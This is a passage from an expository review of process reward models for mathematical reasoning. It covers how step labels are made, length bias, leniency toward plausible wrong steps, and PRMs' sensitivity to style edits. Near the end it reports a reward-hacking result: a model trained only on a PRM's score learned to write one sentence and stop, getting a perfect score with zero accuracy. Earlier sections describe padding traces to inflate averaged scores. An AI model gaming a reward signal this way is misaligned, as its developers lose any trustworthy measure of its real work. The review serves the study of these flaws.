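Strict rules also make labels more consistent. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the rules were unclear. In the study by Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, by contrast, mathematicians with no shared rule disagreed about a single argument. But agreement that a proof fails under the rules does not show that its conclusion is false, or even that the missing step is invalid.

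### "Not shown" is different from "false"

Two raters may agree that a step is true but missing its working, and still label it differently. A strict rater marks it incorrect because the writer didn't justify it, while a lenient rater marks it correct because it is true. If the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the dataset can't record that both raters found the step true but unjustified.

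In another proof from *LogicGraph*, the puzzle states that a research team does its fieldwork in spring or summer, and that it will complete its study if it works in summer. A model cited these two statements and concluded that the team completes the study. That doesn't follow from them, since the team might have worked in spring. But the puzzle also states that the team has advanced sensors, and that a team with such sensors completes its study if it works in spring. The conclusion is therefore true, but the model didn't cite all the statements needed to prove it.

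The researchers' scheme for classifying errors calls this an "insufficient premise". It has a separate category, "invalid deduction", for conclusions that the premises don't support at all, such as inferring that it is raining because the ground is wet. Together with the step that DeepSeek wrongly rejected, that gives three kinds of case:

| Step | Does the conclusion follow from the statements cited? | Can the reader complete the argument? |
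|---|---|---|
| *R* or *M*, and each rules out *I*, so *I* is false | Yes | Yes, by working through both cases |
| Spring or summer fieldwork, so the study is completed | No | Yes, with two other statements in the puzzle |
| The ground is wet, so it is raining | No | No |

A formal checker that uses only the cited statements will accept the argument about *R* and *M* and reject the other two. A lenient human might also accept the fieldwork argument. The judges mentioned earlier were lenient in this way when they accepted a step with a missing premise, because the missing rule was on the puzzle's own list. The step was not false, but the model had not shown it.

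These distinctions are hard to apply consistently without a written rule. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that language models changed their standard for correct reasoning and sometimes reversed a verdict partway through an answer. The models also wrote proofs containing errors they could recognize when shown the same inference in isolation. A model judge may therefore excuse an omission in one trace and penalize a similar one in the next.

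PRM800K's neutral label doesn't specifically mean that the working is missing, so it does not solve the problem. A separate "not shown" label would let developers decide how to handle omissions. They could ask the model to fill in the missing working and then grade the result. They could also count the step as a failure when training a model to write complete proofs, and exclude it when training one to recognize false statements.

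The label would also be more accurate for raters who lack expertise. In the disease-test example, a rater who doesn't know where 0.0891 comes from can truthfully report that the solution doesn't explain it, but has no grounds for calling the solution wrong. A rater who knows Bayes's theorem might see nothing missing, so the instructions have to specify what a reader should be able to fill in. For example, Dekoninck and colleagues let a model cite a theorem without proving it if the theorem was well known enough to have a Wikipedia article.

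## Whether longer reasoning gets higher scores

A model that loses marks for skipping steps can respond by showing its working or by padding, which means repeating or restating things without changing the argument. Padding raises the score if longer reasoning scores higher regardless of content. People call this "length bias", but the term covers three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that raters prefer padded traces, that process reward models (PRMs) give padded steps higher scores, and that the usual way of combining step scores rewards extra steps.

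### Do people and model judges prefer padding?

There seems to be no good experiment in which people rate both an original reasoning trace and a version padded without changing whether it is correct. The closest experiments change the content as well as the length.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people how likely a model's answers to quiz and exam questions were to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no explanation. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they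 rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% with no explanation and the 50% expected from guessing.

In terms of the rater model, the extra text made people more willing to accept an answer but did not increase *d*, the difference they could perceive between valid and invalid reasoning. This is what one would expect from padding, but the models wrote a new explanation at each length, so the long ones may have contained arguments that the short ones lacked.

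People don't always favor longer text. Participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found R1's traces harder to follow than summaries of them. This is compatible with the quiz study's result, because Bhambri and colleagues asked for summaries of under 100 words, about the length of a "long" explanation in the quiz study. Readers may find a hundred words reassuring but several thousand exhausting.

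*Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) tested model judges on questions that contain their own answers. One says that a man has been writing for 20 years, then asks how many years he has been writing. The judges compared a one-line correct answer with a long answer full of needless calculation. When the long answer was wrong, GPT-4 still chose it 34% of the time, and ChatGPT consistently preferred it. Both judges are now old models, and the short answer showed no reasoning, so the study did not compare a reasoning trace with a padded copy of it.

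*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested newer models as judges on 50 pairs of general answers, with one answer in each pair about 2.8 times as long as the other. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
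| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score comes from a difference of six pairs, so its preference for shorter answers could be noise. The larger positive scores are less likely to be noise, but the answers were not reasoning traces, and some of the longer ones may have been more helpful.

### How CoLD measured length bias in PRMs

The evidence about PRMs is more direct. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions by either repeating each step word for word or having a DeepSeek model rewrite it more verbosely. They told the model to keep the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% kept their meaning.

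The same PRM then scored both versions, and the longer steps consistently received higher scores. The paper plots the score distributions but doesn't give an average increase, so the size of the effect is unclear. The higher scores may not be a response to length alone, because rewriting can also make a step more fluent or explicit. In the paper's example, "Figure out *r*" becomes "Determine the value of *r*", followed by a fuller sentence.

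Zheng and colleagues represent the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

- The step determines its correctness, which affects the PRM's score. This is the path that should matter.
- The step also determines its length, which affects the score separately. This is the bias.
- Other features, such as fluency and the type of problem, also affect the score, but the researchers consider their influence minor.

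They define length bias as the change in score that would result from changing a step's length while keeping its meaning and correctness fixed. Their simplest correction subtracts a penalty proportional to length:

$$r^*(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Here *r* is the PRM's score for step *x*, *ℓ* is the number of tokens, and α sets the size of the penalty. A second correction trains a small model, the bias estimator, to predict how much of the score is due to length. Training reduces the correlation between the corrected score and length within correct steps and within incorrect steps separately, because the two groups may differ in length for legitimate reasons.

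The third method trains the PRM and the estimator together. Training penalizes the PRM for scores that track length and rewards the estimator for output that does. The researchers also add noise to the estimator's input so that it can't easily read the meaning of the step. The corrected score is

$$r^*(x) = \big(r(x) - c\big)\,\sigma\big(b(x)\big)$$

where *b* is the estimator's output and *c* is a constant. A value of *c* = 1.1 generally worked well. Since *r* lies between 0 and 1, the first factor is then always negative, so a larger σ(*b*) lowers the score. It does so most for steps that the PRM already rates poorly.

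### What the correction achieved

To test these methods, Zheng and colleagues had a PRM choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, eight original and eight lengthened. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, combining all three corrections raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 49.2%, or 22 more problems out of 500. The average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313 tokens. On GSM-Plus, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.8%.

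The fall in length is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because half the candidates were artificially lengthened and a PRM can save many tokens just by choosing an original over its padded copy. That choice shouldn't affect accuracy, since the two should be equally correct, so the gain suggests that length had sometimes led the PRM to choose a wrong solution over a right one. It doesn't show how often this happens when the candidates aren't padded.

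The gains also varied. Adding the estimator and penalty to an existing PRM, EurusPRM, without joint training lowered its accuracy on one set of MATH500 solutions from 43.2% to 42.0%. The length penalty alone gave 44.8% in one table and 43.2% in another, so it either made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. With a very large penalty, the full method's accuracy dropped to 38.8%, presumably because the PRM began to reject necessary steps.

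### Averages, minimums and products

A PRM gives one score per step, but choosing between whole traces requires a single number. Developers can take the average of the step scores, the lowest one, or their product. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out how restatements affect an average. If a trace has *k* steps averaging $\bar r$, and someone inserts *m* restatements averaging $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the average changes by

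$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\big)$$

The average therefore rises exactly when the restatements score higher on average than the original steps. This can easily happen, because repeating an established fact is less likely to introduce an error than deriving a new one. Suppose five steps average 0.70 and someone adds three restatements that each score 0.95. The average rises by 3/8 × 0.25, to about 0.79, even though the restatements add nothing to the proof.

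The table shows two traces with the same three restatements added to each. In one, every step scores 0.70. In the other, four steps score 0.95 and a probable mistake scores 0.10.

| Way of combining scores | Five steps at 0.70: before | After | Four at 0.95, one at 0.10: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.081 | 0.070 |

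Padding raises the average step score despite the mistake, but it doesn't raise the minimum. Each restatement scored at 0.95 lowers the product, but so would a useful step with the same score. Ten sound steps at 0.95 give a product of about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. A developer who uses the product to discourage padding may therefore end up favoring compressed reasoning.

These calculations assume that the original steps keep their scores. But a PRM's score for each step depends on the steps before it, so adding a restatement can change the scores of later steps, and could therefore change even the minimum.

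### Restatements added to 4,687 traces

To test whether longer reasoning gets higher scores, Shihab and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write reasoning traces for 1,000 mathematics problems and put a plausible error into half of the traces. After they discarded unusable traces, 4,687 remained. They inserted sentences such as "Let me restate what we have so far", each followed by a paraphrase, and scored every trace by averaging the scores of its steps.

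They measured the *inflation rate*, which is the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value, and how far the correlation between score and correctness fell.

| PRM | Original correlation with correctness | Fall in correlation | Inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.09 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.09 | 38.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 22.4% |
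| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.41 | 0.05 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.10 | −0.06 | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores rose by more than 10% for nearly half of the traces. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027, even though 22.4% of traces gained more than 10%, and its correlation with correctness fell the most. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its scores were only weakly correlated with correctness to begin with.

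Math-Shepherd's results are possible because only large increases count toward the inflation rate. If three traces rise from 0.20 to 0.30 and seven fall from 0.80 to 0.70, the inflation rate is 30% but the average drops by 0.04. The 10% threshold is also easier to pass from a low starting score. A trace at 0.20 needs to gain only 0.02, while one at 0.95 can't pass if scores stop at 1. We therefore can't tell from the 47.6% figure whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's average score rose or fell, or by how much.

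The experiment also included a model judge, Llama 3 8B, which gave one verdict on each whole trace. The correlation between its verdicts and correctness fell by only 0.01 after the restatements. This is the closest available test of whether a model judge rewards padding in a reasoning trace. But it covers one small model and includes no count of how many more traces the judge accepted, so it leaves the question largely open.

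### Why other experiments found the opposite

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that padding a response can lower its score. They tested five ordinary reward models, which score whole responses, on grade-school math. Each model compared a wrong solution with a concise or padded version of a correct one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the padded correct ones 477.

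An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, but 83.7% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. AllenAI's model dropped from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrecting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the padded versions and may also have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score.

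Part of the conflict with CoLD and EST-PRM comes from differences between the scoring models. Restatements can raise an average of step scores, but a reward model that scores a whole response has no such average. The contrast between DeBERTa and the newer models suggests that training also matters. Step-level judgments don't always favor length, either. GPT-5-mini underrated long steps in *LUCID*, and Tiwari and colleagues found almost no change in PRM scores after verbosity edits.

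The edits also differ, in that CoLD lengthens existing steps while EST-PRM adds new ones that sound like careful checking. When Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler, the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness fell by only 0.012, about a tenth of the drop with restatements. Cai and colleagues also found that generic filler failed to persuade model judges. The apparent function of the added words may therefore matter more than their number.

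A scoring model can also be right to give longer natural traces lower scores. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several traces for the same question and found that the shortest was more often correct than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. According to *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), accuracy first rises with length and then falls. A reward model that learns this pattern will correctly mark down many long traces, but it will also wrongly mark down a correct trace that someone has padded.

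### When extra length is deserved

In the disease-test example, suppose the one-line solution added that 0.0891 is 9% of the 99% of people who are healthy. A rater who had been stuck could now check the calculation. If the solution instead repeated that the answer is about 9%, the rater would still be stuck. Both additions make the solution longer, but only the explanation of 0.0891 deserves a higher rating.

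Judges do seem to reward length sometimes because it adds useful content. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, including the two that had shown no preference for expanded answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes the higher win rates of longer responses mainly to the extra information they contain.

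Content also seems to be what helps a model that uses a trace. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tested rewrites of the same reasoning at four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words on grade-school problems, by giving each version to other models to complete. It also tested the shortest version padded with fluent filler to the length of the longest. It concluded that content, not length, explains any benefit.

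A step that the model doesn't need may still help a rater. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) calls the final steps of a correct trace redundant if the model still gives the right answer without them. By this definition, more than 60% of steps were redundant for all four models on both mathematics benchmarks, and one step was often enough. But a model that can answer after one step may have worked out the rest internally. A rater who sees only that step would have much less to check, so deleting every "redundant" step could turn a legible trace into compressed reasoning.

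## What process reward models learn from these labels

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the labels on its training steps. If raters regularly mislabel some kind of step, even a perfectly trained PRM will score that kind of step wrongly. Step labels come mainly from people, model judges, or "rollouts", in which a model repeatedly tries to finish the solution from a given step. The source determines how a step that nobody can follow gets labeled.

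### The training loss

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the usual loss for a trace of *T* steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

Here *y* is the label of a step (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and *r* is the PRM's score for it, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the step is labeled correct and 2.3 if it is labeled incorrect. Training therefore penalizes confident disagreement with the label, whether or not the label is right.

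If the PRM can't tell the steps in a group apart, it minimizes its loss by giving each step a score equal to the share of the group that labelers marked correct. For example, if labelers accepted 80% of the polished but invalid steps of some type, the score that minimizes the loss for that type is 0.8. If they rejected 60% of the correct steps that skip some algebra, that score is 0.4.

### People who had to verify each step quickly

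PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and paid labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. To join the main phase, they had to agree with the official labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed more test questions in with the real ones to identify labelers whose work slipped.

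A step counted as neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress. Every other step was negative. The instructions suggested that checking a step should take about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator. If a labeler needed pencil and paper, the step was "bad" because the model hadn't explained it well enough. In the disease-test example, a labeler who needed paper to work out where 0.0891 came from would have followed the rules by rejecting the correct solution.

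The negative label in PRM800K therefore covers both false steps and true steps that are not justified. A PRM trained on it should learn to give compressed reasoning low scores, even if no labeler makes a mistake. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, has a similar rule that a step is bad if verifying it takes extensive effort.

Labelers could also give up on a problem, and the researchers left the resulting labels out of training. They collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 after removing these and the ones from test questions. Leaving out the labels from abandoned problems avoids some bad labels, but the PRM then never trains on the solutions people found hardest to judge, although it may have to score similar ones later.

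In the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the researchers mostly picked solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer. Labelers could see when the final answer was wrong, so they knew to look for an error. This probably reduced false acceptances, but it may also have encouraged labelers to blame whichever step confused them. Labeling stopped at the first negative step, so when a labeler rejected a compressed step, the rest of the solution got no labels.

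The researchers included the neutral label so that developers could decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as positive or negative. The choice made little difference. When the PRM picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, its accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% however the researchers counted neutral steps and combined the step scores.

This PRM was useful, but it still missed some plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that both bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 30 possible outcomes and five ways to exchange balls of the same color, which gives 1/6. The PRM accepted the step that counted five, but Bob by then has two balls of the color Alice moved, so there are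 ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

### Model judges that must give a verdict

A model judge usually has to label every step, including those it can't follow. As in the rater model, its labels for those steps depend on how lenient it is and how plausible the steps look. A PRM trained on these labels would learn the judge's biases.

*PRO-Step* (2026) gives a small example in which two judges agreed least about reasoning steps. Its PRM scores the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers, and the model QwQ-32B supplied the labels. The researchers compared these with a stronger model's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps.

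The low agreement on reasoning steps is weak evidence about illegible reasoning. These steps made up only 10% of the comparison, and the judges had to decide whether each one added "new useful information". Two raters can disagree about that even when both understand the step. The result does show that labels for reasoning steps can be near random even when overall agreement is high. When the research team checked 50 complete traces by hand, they agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels.

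### Rollouts, which need no reader

With Monte Carlo rollouts, nobody has to read the step. A model, called the completer, continues from the step *K* times, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k \text{ is correct}], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_k \text{ is correct}]$$

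If the completer succeeds with probability *p* from a given point, the hard label from *K* rollouts is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With the usual eight rollouts, a wrong step gets the label "correct" 90% of the time if the completer repairs the mistake in a quarter of its attempts. A correct step gets the label "incorrect" 66% of the time if the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it in only 5% of its attempts.

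*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels derived from four open models' rollouts with human labels for 3,400 solutions. Some rollout labels placed the first error too early, mostly on problems the model rarely solved. Others placed it too late. For the stronger Qwen model, these late labels came mostly from problems it usually solved, presumably because it could repair the mistakes. Llama's late labels were spread more evenly across problems it found easy and hard.

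A step that no person can follow can therefore get a positive label. If the step is compressed, its label depends on whether the completer can use it, much like the transfer utility that Roytburg and colleagues measured. If the step is gibberish, the completer may ignore it and solve the problem anyway, in which case the gibberish will count as correct.

Xie and colleagues measured how often hard labels from eight rollouts matched the human labels in PRM800K's test data. Across seven Qwen models, the labels matched 61.0% to 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Some of the mismatches may not be rollout errors, because PRM800K's labelers were supposed to reject steps that were true but hard to verify, while successful rollouts would give those steps a positive label.

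### The same solutions with different labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much the source of the labels matters. They labeled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. They trained a PRM on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

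They tested the three on ProcessBench, where a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or pass the solution if every step is right. The table shows results for grade-school problems (GSM8K) and much harder competition problems (Omni-MATH). The last column shows the average F1 over four datasets, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the two success rates.

| Source of labels | GSM8K: first error found | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
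|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

On the hard problems, the PRM trained on rollouts wrongly flagged 46% of the entirely correct solutions, compared with 5% for the one trained on the judge's labels. The solutions were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference. *SCAN* would predict this difference, since a completer that fails on hard problems will mark many correct steps as wrong. On the easy problems, the rollout labels produced the better PRM.

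The human labels gave the best result from the smallest dataset, but that comparison is less controlled. PRM800K contains different solutions written by a different model, and its labelers had looked for errors in convincing wrong answers.

The ranking reversed when the PRMs picked one of eight solutions and were graded on its final answer. The PRM trained on rollouts averaged 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. All three did slightly worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%). A rollout label estimates how likely a solution is to reach the correct answer, which helps with choosing an answer even when the label is a poor measure of whether a step is valid. A developer who evaluates PRMs only by the answers they choose could therefore miss serious errors in how they score reasoning.

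Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sets of labels. The rollout label and the judge's label marked the same first error, or both marked none, in only about 40% of the solutions. In the other 60%, at least one of the two labels must have been wrong.

Some errors also seem to arise after labeling. Xie and colleagues list ProcessBench results for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that labeled the 860,000 solutions. It found 36.6% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, while the PRM trained on its labels found 22.3%. The judge's average F1 was 61.2, and the PRM's was 46.5. The PRM was about a tenth of the judge's size and could not write out its reasoning. The comparison is rough because the judge may also have had a different prompt when it labeled the solutions, but it suggests that a PRM can be more lenient than its labels.

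### PRMs that accept plausible wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes leniency its main criticism of process reward models (PRMs). It collects results for four PRMs, and for GPT-4o as a judge, on PRMBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect steps. The last column gives each model's sensitivity, *d′*, calculated from the other two columns.

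| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 0.9 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 1.2 |

Qwen's PRM accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong steps. Its *d′* is about the same as GPT-4o's, so the two differ mostly in how readily they accept a step. Not all PRMs are lenient, since GenPRM rejected 48% of correct steps.

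Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to an imbalance in the labels. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions are correct as a whole, but 73.1% of the steps are, because a solution that goes wrong usually starts with several sound steps. The training loss could turn this imbalance into leniency. When a PRM can't predict whether a step is correct, it minimizes its expected loss by scoring the step 0.73, the overall share of correct labels. With a cutoff of 0.5, it will pass every such step.

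The imbalance explanation has some weaknesses. Imbalance raises the scores of correct and incorrect steps alike, so a developer could offset much of the effect by raising the cutoff for accepting a step. It also doesn't explain why a PRM would score a plausible wrong step above a correct one. The imbalance figures come from PRM800K, but the main PRM the researchers tested was trained on labels from rollouts and a model judge. When they retrained that PRM with the ordinary loss on their own data, which pairs correct steps with wrong ones, it still accepted 67% of wrong steps. If those pairs were balanced, as the design implies, imbalance can't be the main reason it accepted so many wrong steps.

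Their own method, PRISM, replaces the loss. It shows the PRM a correct and a wrong step that could follow the same text, and trains it to score the correct one higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula for preference labels. This reduced acceptance of wrong steps from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also reduced acceptance of correct steps from 95.4% to 87.3%. By these figures, *d′* stayed at about 1.2, so at its default cutoff the PRM had mainly become stricter. (The researchers do report a better trade-off than the original PRM's across a range of cutoffs.)

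PRISM could penalize compressed reasoning especially heavily. To get enough wrong steps, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong because they came too early. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before simplifying, and the PRM is trained to reject that step even though the root may be right. Such pairs helped expand the training data from about 26,000 pairs to about 220,000. The paper doesn't report how the PRM treats correct solutions that skip steps.

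### Are false rejections harmless?

Agrawal and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that false acceptances do more damage. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and a developer samples a very large number of them and picks one that it accepts. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong ones that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

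$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

which is below 1 however many solutions the developer samples. If instead it accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones, the chance still approaches 1, and only the search takes longer.

The result is correct, but it treats the two errors separately, and real PRMs make both. If a reward model also rejects a share β of the correct solutions, the limit becomes

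$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Say 30% of solutions are correct and the reward model accepts half of the wrong ones. If it accepts every correct solution, a solution picked from those it accepts is correct 46% of the time. If it also rejects half of the correct ones, that figure drops to 30%, the same as picking at random from all the solutions.

False rejections can also matter in reinforcement learning. In the standard formula that the paper uses, training multiplies the original probability of a step by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β), where β here is how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. With β = 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.3 makes it about 20 times as likely relative to its alternatives, and underrating a correct step by 0.3 reduces its relative likelihood by the same factor. A PRM that consistently underrates compressed reasoning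 would therefore train a model to stop writing it.

### Which steps matter to the model

A rollout can also measure how much a step matters. Du and colleagues define a step's importance as its advantage, the probability that the model reaches its final answer after writing the step minus the probability just before:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next step. They estimated these probabilities from 50 rollouts at each point, which gives an estimate near 50% a standard error of 7 percentage points (with the eight rollouts common in PRM training, it would be 18). Because of this noise, they looked for lasting shifts along the trace and called a step consequential if it was very likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test qualified.

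This is how they could tell apart the two similar self-checks mentioned earlier. The one that made no difference was about the problem setup. The one that raised the probability from 52% to 94% was about a point's coordinates, where the model had made a sign error.

Model judges were poor at finding consequential steps from the text, so the researchers trained "critics", which score steps as a PRM does but are trained to predict importance. They then checked the 0.5% of steps that each critic ranked highest. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, close to the maximum of 61–62% that measurement noise would allow. In traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8–16% were, against a possible 72%. The critics may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

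These results don't show that PRMs are bad at recognizing valid steps, because a step can be correct without being important. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a long true-or-false expression. A step that evaluates one part may be correct and logically necessary, yet have no measured importance because the model would have got that part right anyway. A labeler would be right to mark that step correct, and to give the two self-checks the same label.

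The results limit how well a developer can expect a PRM to find the steps responsible for a success. They also count against assuming that a PRM can infer rollout labels from the text alone, since those labels depend on what a particular model would do next. The critics did even worse when the target was a step's effect on reaching the *correct* answer.

### Style edits and corrupted logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether PRMs respond to style or to logic. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, either changing only the wording or introducing an error, and scored each solution with the PRMs before and after the edit. They used the lowest step score as the solution's score for Qwen's PRM, and the last step's score for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of eventual success.

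| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The style edits had almost no effect. CoLD and EST-PRM found that longer traces can score higher, but they made different edits, and EST-PRM averaged the step scores.

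Both PRMs responded less consistently to changes in logic. Qwen's scores dropped sharply when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but barely changed when the question was removed. Skywork's scores fell by only 0.15 when a false assumption was added to the reasoning. This small drop may not be a failure. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then continues. If the later steps ignore the assumption, the chance of a correct answer may not change much.

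The paper's text and its table of averages conflict on the results for swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly moved, but the table shows a larger drop for Qwen. Either way, at least one PRM often gave high scores to solutions to a different problem.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models (PRMs) are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. Their own edits don't support this for ordinary text, since rewording it made no difference and wrong numbers made a large one. These PRMs seem to check some things and miss others.

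### Rewarding a model only for its PRM score

The stronger evidence comes from a training experiment. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, with the PRM score as the only reward.

With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

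The PRMs gave high scores to solutions that were almost all wrong, which is better evidence of their flaws than the flat accuracy. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so even a good reward would have done little to raise its accuracy. In the PRISM experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0% on AIME after training with either the original PRM or the stricter one. A comparison run that rewarded correct final answers would show how much improvement was possible.

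To find out how much of Skywork's increase came from style, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that rephrasing removed is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The remaining 57% is the part of the gain that remained after rephrasing. It may reflect better reasoning, but it could also reflect features such as the structure of the solution or the kinds of steps it contains. The 43% is uncertain too, because the researchers don't report rephrasing the *untrained* model's solutions. If rephrasing lowers any solution's score somewhat, part of the 0.169 doesn't reflect what the model learned.

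The 43% figure can be reconciled with the tiny effect of the style edits, because the edits were tested on the larger Skywork PRM and on ordinary solutions. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever wording a PRM overrates, so it can find weaknesses that a random rewording would almost never expose.

### Did the labels cause these failures?

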